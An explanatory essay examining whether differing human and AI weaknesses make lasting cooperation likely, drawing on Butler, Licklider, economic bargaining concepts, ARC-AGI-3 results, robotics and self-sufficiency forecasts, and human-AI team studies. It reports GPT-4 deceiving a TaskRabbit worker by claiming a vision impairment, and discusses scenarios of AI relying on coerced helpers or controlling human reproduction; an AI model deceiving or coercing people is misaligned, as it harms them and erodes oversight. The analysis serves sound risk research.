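# Do complementary limitations make cooperation between humans and advanced AI likely?

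## What is the argument that humans and AI will need each other?

According to the complementarity argument, we can expect humans and advanced AI to cooperate because they have different weaknesses. Each can do things the other does badly or cannot do at all, so on this view both do better as partners than as rivals. Economists, legal scholars and the heads of AI companies have put forward versions of the argument, and its central idea is older than the computer.

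The argument is appealing partly because, if needing people is enough to make an AI treat them well, nobody has to build one that cares about them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, rejects the argument but fairly describes the hope behind it, which is that exchange would keep the relationship good for humans whatever the AI cares about. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Mohseni cites, thinks instead that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

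Spelled out, the argument consists of four claims:

1. The limits of humans and the limits of AI differ, and will go on differing.
2. Humans and AI achieve more by working together than by working apart.
3. Each party gains more by cooperating with the other than by taking from it or ignoring it.
4. All this stays true as AI grows more capable.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Two parties may have very different strengths and still gain nothing from working together, because handing work back and forth takes more effort than it saves. A large joint gain also does not determine how the parties will treat each other. For example, a farmer and a horse plough far more ground together than either would alone, but the horse has not consented to the arrangement.

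### Butler, Licklider and Lovelock

The English writer Samuel Butler made this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals had. He expected machines to overtake people, and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to us. But he thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on people as people depend on livestock. People would help to produce new machines, feed and repair them, and turn dead ones into new ones.

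The letter is partly a joke (in a footnote Butler finds a rudimentary organ on the bowl of his tobacco pipe), but it contains both the argument and its main weakness. Butler thought the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and that people would help them get there because people profit from better machines. He ended by advising people to destroy every machine immediately.

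The comparison with livestock is also less comforting than it sounds, because people depend on sheep and eat them. Butler saw the problem and replied that machines cannot eat us. But if that is why people are safe, their safety depends on what machines need people for, and much less on the mere fact that machines need them. Lo and Zhao (2026), who use Butler's sentence as the epigraph to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, add that a line of AI systems can rely on human resources to spread and still gain no advantage over its competitors from benefiting people.

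Nearly a century after Butler, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made the idea an engineering goal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). The paper begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped for a similar closeness between people and computers, based on a comparison of their limits. People are slow and make errors, but they do many things in parallel and change their plans when they learn something new. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate, but they carried out only one or a few elementary operations at a time and could not depart from their programs.

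Licklider had some evidence that people and machines would complement each other, though only from his own work. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for data, converting it into comparable form and plotting graphs. A machine could take over nearly all of that, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare events for which nobody had written a routine.

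This argument supports only the claims that humans and computers have different limits and that joint work is valuable. The fig tree comparison makes it look stronger than it is, because the fig dies out without its insect, whereas a computer in 1960 would not have been harmed if its operators went home. Licklider also did not expect the differences to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" of partnership. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the symbiosis, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Some of the limits he listed no longer hold. Systems such as ChatGPT work in ordinary human language, and their users do not have to lay out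 every alternative in advance.

Licklider also described some large automated systems of his day in which the remaining operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. They were there more to help the machine than to get help from it, and he refused to call this symbiosis. Such systems still need people, but only until engineers automate the remaining work.

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (the idea that living things and their planet form one system that keeps itself habitable), based the argument on climate rather than work. His book *Novacene* (2019) predicts electronic beings, which he calls cyborgs, that will design themselves and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract that Nautilus published in 2020, he rules out a war between humans and cyborgs because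 they will need each other. Electronic life also has to stay cool, and "initially at least" it will need people and the rest of the organic world to regulate the Earth's temperature. *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C, above which even silicon-based intelligence could not cope.

If all of this is right, the cyborgs have a reason to keep plankton and trees. Lovelock says that leaves remove carbon dioxide from the air, and that tiny sea organisms have locked vast amounts of it away in their shells, which became chalk. Humans, however, burn fossil fuel, which he blames for about half of the recent rise in carbon dioxide. Cyborgs who wanted a cool planet could therefore look after the biosphere and do without people.

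Lovelock gave a partial answer in Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, where he described the human role as more a matter of intelligence than of metabolism. But he expected cyborgs to have far more intelligence than humans. Even the biosphere may be safe only for a while. Euronews (2019) reports his suggestions that cyborgs might cool the Earth with mirrors and replace carbon-based plants with silicon ones, and quotes his forecast that organic Gaia will probably die in the end.

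### Brynjolfsson and Altman

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about the economy. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when AI lets people do things they could not do before, people "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their bargaining power in labour markets and in politics. That power comes from controlling something others cannot do without, such as knowledge that exists only in a worker's head. Where AI copies what people already do, he expects them to lose that power, and he thinks technologists, businesses and governments currently have too much incentive to build this kind of AI. His essay therefore reads more as a warning than as a prediction that complementarity will last.

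Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people and do not care very much about machines. That preference may well keep people buying from one another, but it belongs to human customers and does not give an AI any reason to need them. In the same essay, Altman imagines robots that run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and build more robots, which would mean that Butler's end date had arrived.

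Other writers base the argument on scarcity or law. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that a limited supply of computing could keep people in well-paid work. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts so that people can trade with them.

### The terms

Two parties have *complementary limitations* when each is weak where the other is strong. For example, a driver may have no sense of direction, while the passenger reads maps well but cannot drive.

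Much confusion about AI comes from mixing up two economic concepts. A party has an *absolute advantage* in producing something if it needs fewer resources to do so than another party, and a *comparative advantage* if it gives up less of other things to do so. Suppose Ana cooks a dinner in 20 minutes and cleans her flat in 30, while her neighbour Ben takes 90 minutes to cook a dinner and 45 to clean an identical flat. Ana has the absolute advantage in both jobs. But Ben has the comparative advantage in cleaning, because in the time it takes to clean a flat, Ana could cook one and a half dinners and Ben only half of one. If Ana cooks for both of them and Ben cleans both flats, her chores fall from 50 minutes to 40 and his from 135 to 90. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything could still gain from trading with them.

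Biologists call a relationship *mutualism* if it leaves both parties better off than they would be apart. When a beekeeper puts hives in an orchard, the beekeeper gets honey and the grower gets more fruit. *Dependence* is the share of what a party can achieve that it would lose if the other stopped contributing, and independence is the remainder. A market stall that sells 100 loaves a day but could get only 30 without its baker is 70 per cent dependent on that baker. Both can benefit from the arrangement even if one needs it much more, since the baker supplies twenty other stalls and may hardly depend on this one.

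Mohseni's criticism depends on the difference between the *pre-AI baseline* and the *disagreement point*. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before AI. The disagreement point is what each party ends up with if the two fail to agree, including any harm they then do each other. For example, a village shop earns its owner £100 a day. A supermarket chain offers to run the shop as a branch and pay the owner £75. If the owner refuses, the chain will open across the road, and the shop's earnings will drop to £60. The owner's baseline is £100 and the disagreement point is £60, so the owner accepts the £75. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, and nobody has used force, but the owner is £25 a day worse off than before the chain came, because bargaining only protects a party from ending up below its disagreement point.

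The baseline is a modest standard in one respect. If AI made the world a thousand times richer and left people slightly better off than before, the relationship would still count as good for them. Mohseni grants that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently, but he uses the baseline because the hope itself is that people will be better off for having AI around.

*Leverage* is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do to them. A plumber can leave the bathroom unfinished, and the customer can withhold the fee or write a damaging review. A party has leverage over anyone who depends on it, but it can also have leverage over someone who needs nothing from it if it can do them enough harm.

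*Alignment* here means the degree to which an AI system acts for the good of humans for its own sake, not in exchange for something. A parent and a restaurant cook may both feed a child every evening, but only the parent continues if the money runs out. Lo and Zhao instead call an AI aligned if it gives up some of its own resources to provide a service to humans, whatever the reason. None of this implies that an AI has feelings or wishes. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems reliably act as if they pursued goals.

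### Three meanings of cooperation

People who say that humans and AI will cooperate may mean that the two will work jointly on a task, as when a doctor and an image classifier read the same scan. Licklider was mostly concerned with this kind of cooperation. The natural measure of it is the *team gain*, which is how much better the pair does than the better of its two members working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces a long dispute over how to picture such work. Licklider wrote of a colleague, while the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in 1962, described computers as part of a system for extending human intellect, which makes them closer to tools. The dispute hardly matters for measuring the team gain, because AI can improve the result without benefiting from the work, just as a scalpel improves a surgeon's.

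Cooperation can also mean peaceful trade, in which two parties with their own goals exchange things and leave each other's property alone. A tool cannot be a trading partner, so it matters here whether AI has goals of its own. If AI remains a tool without them, Mohseni points out, the second party is the people who control it, and the question becomes what those people need from everyone else.

The most demanding meaning of cooperation is a lasting relationship that is good for both sides. The deal between the shop and the supermarket was peaceful trade, but it did not meet this standard even on its first day. A relationship can also meet the standard for years and then stop doing so if one party finds another supplier or learns to do the work itself. Butler's kindly machines, Lovelock's peace and the hope that Mohseni attacks all involve cooperation in this sense, whereas most of the experimental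 evidence concerns people and AI systems working together on a single task.

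## What does AI still need from people, and for how long?

The complementarity argument requires that humans and AI have different limits and that this remains so. One general reason to expect this is that minds differ in kind, not only in how intelligent they are, so no mind could be the best at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued for this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He described a mind as a mixture of many abilities and rejected the idea that intelligence is a ladder on which machines are climbing towards people. In his view, an engineer who improves one ability usually weakens another, so a machine designed to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialised machine.

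In *Complementary Intelligence*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026) represents each kind of intelligence as an arrow, whose direction is its mix of abilities and whose length is how much of that mix it has. Chess-style search, language models and human intelligence all point in different directions, and making one arrow longer may not take it far in the direction of another. Togelius concludes that AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, many times over, and also that it never will.

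His evidence comes from the history of AI. Chess programs examine enormous numbers of moves, while people look at a few and are better at judging the resulting positions. In DeepMind's experiments with Atari games, a network played each game for the equivalent of 38 days, whereas a person can usually learn one in under an hour. Changing the colours on the screen left the trained network unable to play. Language models do not change as people use them, so the software around them has to store written notes in place of long-term memories. Robots still have trouble with door handles.

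Even if all of this is true, people could still have nothing to offer. Suppose a person scores 2 on one ability and 3 on another, and an AI scores 20 and 6. Their arrows point in quite different directions, but the AI is better at both. More generally, an arrow of length *m* at an angle θ to the human one reaches *m* cos θ along the human direction, so at 60 degrees it only has to be twice as long as the human arrow to reach as far. An arrow at a right angle would never reach as far, whatever its length, but language models already write, translate and program, so their arrow is clearly not at a right angle to ours. Kelly's argument about trade-offs has a similar gap. A specialised machine may well beat a general one, but the specialised machine is also AI, and a company can build as many of them as it likes.

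Togelius also recommends that researchers build systems that do what people cannot or will not do, such as trading in microseconds or playing every minor character in a video game. He suggests that copying all human abilities may even be immoral, because people want to matter. But he notes that many researchers are trying to give language models the ability to learn continuously, which is one of the differences on his list. Like Brynjolfsson, he describes a difference that will last only if people choose to keep it.

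### Puzzle games that people find easy

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests several of the weaknesses that Togelius describes. Each game puts the player in an unfamiliar two-dimensional world without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people can solve all of them.

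When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. A month later, Togelius wrote that language models were still atrocious at video games, unless the game was famous and someone had built elaborate software to help. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

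That figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and this one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, and the score rose to 99.9 per cent. Memory seems to explain nearly all of the difference. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2 per cent with the Standard harness.

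OpenAI had already noticed this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels with settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

The higher figure is more informative about whether AI still needs people for this kind of thinking, because a company that puts an AI to work will give it whatever memory software is available. Critics think this figure overstates the model's ability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from independent researchers that record scores like Astra's rely on heavy optimisation of the set-up. The Standard harness is indeed fairer for comparing different companies' models.

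With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. By November 2026 several models had scores similar to Astra's. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, so they should be compared with Astra's 99.9, not its 62.7. Most smaller models on the list are still below 6 per cent.

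People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, and Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, which would have bought almost 1,500 attempts. But prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall quickly, so people's lower price is a weak basis for a lasting partnership. The games' fixed rules and definite endings are a better reason to be cautious about Astra's result. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and says that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

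### Chips, power and repairs

ARC-AGI-3 does not test physical work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists the physical work that AI systems would have to take over if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain their power supply and data centers. They could make more copies of themselves for a while by writing more efficient code. After that, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants.

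Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later discussed the list with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they disagree sharply about chip factories. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and the textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

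Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because it is worth automating. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games gives this second argument some support, though trial and error is riskier in a chip factory than in a puzzle game, because a bad setting can ruin a batch of wafers.

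Lee also doubts that replacing the workers would be hugely profitable, since machines already do most of the routine work and the factory might not run much faster without people. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese manufacturer, can make. Automation would be profitable because it would let manufacturers build more factories, including in countries that lack trained staff. This seems right to me for chip factories but less convincing for the thousands of dull components that go into them, and Cotra relies on general-purpose robots for those.

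The work is also spread across many places. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. A robot may do 99 per cent of such a job, but somebody has to be on site for the rest, so a mine in Chile needs a person in Chile. These workers resemble the operators left over in Licklider's automated systems.

AI can also depend on people for work it is able to do itself. For example, people might go on running a power plant that an AI could run, because nobody has handed over the job. Cotra doubts this would last long in the AI industry, where she expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption by no more than a couple of years.

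### Hands

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI will make existing robot bodies useful, as better software did for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the main problem is the bodies themselves. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and it is hard to build a machine that can pick up any object without crushing it.

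Durability worries him at least as much. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He also remembers visiting Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and writing that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough.

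The AI that controls robots also depends on people for training data. The internet is full of text but contains little that a robot could use to learn how hands move. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they work. But each hour of film helps to make the next hour less necessary, which is the process Butler predicted.

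### Who chooses the research?

AI systems can now solve some research problems that people give them. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. That weakens Togelius's April complaint that language models produce few if any truly novel insights despite having broader knowledge than any person.

However, a system can solve a famous conjecture without being able to decide which questions deserve years of work. In January, Cotra wrote that AI agents still trailed people at learning on the job and at long, open-ended projects, even where they beat experts at single tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results are only slightly relevant here, because Astra had to discover the goal of each game but a designer had already set it. Even if people keep choosing the direction of work, AI may not need them to. A company's researchers may keep control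 of its priorities because they care about the outcome, even after an AI could set those priorities just as well.

### Can AI learn from its own output?

Companies trained today's language models on text that people wrote, but language models now produce a growing share of the text online. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process for several generations. The output got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

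This happens partly because rare things drop out. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). A model trained only on a sample without the word can't learn it, and neither can a model trained only on that model's output. With each round of training, more rare things disappear, until little variety remains.

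This would make people permanently useful as a source of fresh text if companies threw away their old data with each new generation of models, but they have no reason to. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data at each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model where the error can be calculated exactly, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the data, and its noise adds only 1/*n*² of the original error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

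Work from 2025 mostly supports the reply. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues) counts eight definitions of collapse and argues that the most pessimistic predictions assume conditions unlike real training. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues) shows mathematically that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues) reports training more than 1,000 language models and finding that a mixture of one-third machine-rephrased text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text by itself gave no such speed-up.

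In some subjects, a model can get corrections from something other than people. Zhao and colleagues, in *Absolute Zero* (2025), had a model invent its own programming problems and ran the code to check its answers. The model improved at programming and mathematics without human-written problems, although it had first learned from human text. Nobody can check a joke or a diplomatic letter by running it, so people probably remain more useful as judges there.

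Even where AI needs human data, though, it may not need living people to keep producing it. Companies already have copies of the books and web pages. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, AI would lose new information about people and their world, but it would keep the old record. AI therefore depends much less on today's writers than on the people who film themselves doing household chores such as washing up.

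### When AI hires people

In a few documented cases, AI systems have got people to do things for them. The best known is a 2023 test of an early version of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the solution. A researcher was carrying out the model's actions in the browser and giving it some guidance, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could hire people by itself, only that a model might deceive a worker when the truth would get in the way of its task.

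Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes people knowingly working for an AI. The company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office and could ask staff at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. Claude was not told that Andon Labs was also acting as its wholesaler. The shop lost money, and at one point Claude announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

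RentAHuman, a marketplace for this kind of work, opened in February 2026. People list their skills and location, an AI agent finds them through a software interface, and the worker receives cryptocurrency when the job is done, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Others requested photographs, restaurant reviews or a parcel pickup from the post office. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that most workers asked for between $25 and $70 an hour, and that people often seemed to be setting up the agents' tasks.

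The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days offering his labor to AI agents and earned nothing. He first advertised himself at $5 an hour and heard from no one, then applied for jobs. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Another job paid 50 cents per flyer, but the flyers were not ready when he arrived. Every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

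Rogers had many competitors. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives early figures of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about 1,000 people for each agent. By December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles and said it held payments in escrow until the work was done. It also invited customers to commission data from people.

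The marketplace shows that software sometimes needs people to do physical tasks. It is weak evidence that AI needs people for its own purposes, because the agents mostly seem to be acting for other people. An agent that needs somebody to collect a parcel also does not need any particular person, so with 1,000 candidates available it has little reason to offer good terms.

### People as spare parts

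Even an AI that didn't need people on an ordinary day might find them useful in a disaster. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a superintelligent AI might keep humans as emergency caretakers. A severe solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a fault that spread through every system could disable computers and robots together, while people would survive and could improvise repairs. Cotra also lists geomagnetic storms among the dangers an AI population would have to prepare for. In an evolutionary model of AI populations, people also restore failed systems.

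A backup should not fail for the same reasons as the thing it backs up, and people and robots are vulnerable to different disasters, such as plagues for people and solar storms for robots. But people have to be better than the other available backups, such as shielded robots in a bunker. Suppose a disaster that stops the machines has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the spare robots could restart everything in 95 per cent of cases, and people could rescue the AI in half of the remaining cases. People would then save the AI about once in 4,000 years. An AI that cared about the very distant future might still keep people as insurance, but it would have to weigh the benefit against the resources needed to feed them and the risk that they would rebel.

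The caretakers would also need to be able to do the repairs. In A. Nobody's essay, the AI would provide all the caretakers' food and comfort so that they want to keep it running. People who lived like that might struggle to feed themselves after a power failure, let alone restart a chip factory, if Lee is right about how much of the necessary knowledge comes from practice. They would have to keep doing some of the work themselves.

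The argument also doesn't protect many people. A. Nobody's essay predicts that the AI would keep the population as small as possible and restrict who may have children, which would leave nearly everyone far worse off than before AI. The essay concludes that an AI would not truly need humans, who would be at best an extra layer of redundancy, and that the whole scenario is unlikely.

### How long until AI could manage alone?

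Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not to happen within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

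Some of this disagreement is about how many robots the job would take. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoids this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, and they will pass 100 million during the fourteenth year. Cotra's date is feasible on this path if 10 million robots are enough, but not if AI needs the 100 million to a billion that Lee has in mind. This calculation assumes that the doubling has already begun and that no robot wears out. If robots kept breaking down every week, as Lee fears, much of the output would go toward replacing them.

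Cotra also sees an alternative to humanoid robots. She thinks a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory work and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, which would make the problems with humanoids' elbows and batteries irrelevant. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it could take decades to develop. How long AI will need people therefore depends largely on how quickly intelligence alone can produce new physical technology, and we can learn very little about that from puzzle-game scores.

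Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee does not object. But nobody has counted, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time. Over the next few years, Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. If robotics advances quickly but companies still buy specialised machines and hire people to carry parts to them, he will take it as a sign that people remain hard to replace.

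The number of people an AI needs could matter long before it reaches zero. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. He believes this would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough. She warns that an AI could then rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers, without needing anyone else's cooperation.

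## Do humans and AI together outperform either alone?

A company may need technicians to keep its AI running, yet get worse results when it lets people change the AI's answers. Whether people and AI do better together than either does alone depends on which mistakes each makes, and on whether anyone can tell at the time which one is wrong.

### Different errors

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes/no questions. The person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the AI is right equally often on the questions the person gets right and the ones the person gets wrong. Both are right on 72 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2 per cent. They disagree on the other 26 per cent, and the AI is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements.

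When the person and the AI agree, there is nothing to decide, so the team's score depends on how it settles their disagreements. It would score 98 per cent if it always picked the right side, and 90 per cent, the same as the AI alone, if it always sided with the AI. To beat the AI, the team has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69 per cent.

If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, they disagree on 206 of every 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 198 of those. To beat the AI alone, the team has to choose correctly in more than 96 per cent of disagreements, and even a team that always chose correctly would gain only 0.8 of a percentage point. The AI's odds of being right are 99 to 1 and the person's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree the odds are 99 to 4 in the AI's favour, and anyone who overrules it needs evidence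 strong enough to outweigh those odds.

How much a team can gain also depends heavily on the assumption that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. If the AI errs only on questions that the person also gets wrong, it is right whenever they disagree, so no team can beat the AI by choosing between their answers. If the AI errs only on questions that the person gets right, a team that always chose the correct answer when they disagreed would never make a mistake.

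In practice, human and AI errors partly overlap. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that arise when people check AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Voting in groups of three, the people were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been nearly 22 per cent, so people and AI often got the same questions wrong. Even so, someone who always picked the right answer when either the people or Sonnet had it would have scored 78 per cent.

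When exactly one side was right, it was Sonnet only 55 per cent of the time, so a method for choosing between the two answers had to be right only slightly more often than that for the team to beat either side alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, mostly comparing how confident each side was, but found no reliable method. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up with hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sides. Confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

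These questions also gave people a better chance than most work would, because Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which AI already did well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a less selective mixture of tasks and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People did better than the model on just one of the nine sets of questions, a test of spotting deception, where they scored 83.3 per cent and the model scored 81.7.

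Another approach is to show people the AI's suggestions and let them decide. Shi and colleagues tested two versions. In one, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's help. There was a similar drop with Gemini's help on questions Gemini had got wrong. On questions the models had got right, people improved. The comparison does not prove that the help caused these changes, but they are what one would expect if people were copying the AI, which may raise their scores while making them worse partners.

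One of their measurements, though, favours getting a second opinion from people rather than from another AI. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more similar to each other than to people's. Someone who always chose the better answer would have scored 74.9 per cent with the two models and at least 78.1 per cent with either model and the people.

### When AI helps and when it should work alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the problem of overlap mathematically. In the model, somebody has to estimate a quantity about which there are many small clues. The person and the AI have each seen some of the clues, and may have seen some of the same ones. The more clues a party has, the greater its *precision*, meaning the closer its estimates tend to be to the truth. The person's precision is *h*, the AI's is *a*, and the precision of what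 everybody knows beforehand is *p*. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The average squared error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. A person who knew exactly which clues were shared would count each of them once and could never lose by listening to the AI. But people tend to treat a second opinion as independent even when it rests on the same evidence, as when somebody reads one news agency's story in two newspapers and takes it as confirmed. In the model, a person who does this has an average squared error of

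1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

The first part is what the error would be if no clues were shared, and the second part is the price of the overlap.

Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds. The AI starts to help the person once *a* is greater than (2*λ* − 1)(*p* + *h*). If less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, this number is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The AI should replace the person once *a* is greater than

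[*h* − 2*λp* + √((*h* − 2*λp*)² + 8*λh*(*p* + *h*))] / 4*λ*.

A team gain is possible only between the two thresholds. With *p* and *h* both equal to 1, they work out as follows:

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI starts to help at a precision of | AI does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any | 2.56 |
| 50% | any | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

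With little overlap, the person improves the result even when the AI is twice as precise. At 60 per cent overlap, combining the two helps over a much narrower range of AI precision. From 75 per cent, combining them no longer helps, and it is best to use whichever is more precise.

AI progress does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a better model draws more clues from the same pool, such as internet text, its precision rises while the familiar share stays about the same. The pair therefore moves along one row of the table until it passes the upper threshold. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI eventually does better alone unless people get better at using it.

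Supporters of the complementarity argument can fairly reply that the upper threshold exists only because people count shared clues twice. If people learned to separate what the AI adds from what they already know, the threshold would rise, and for a perfect reasoner it would disappear. But this reply works only while the person has some clue that the AI lacks, because otherwise even a perfect reasoner would add nothing. The model also leaves out the time the person spends, which would outweigh a very small gain.

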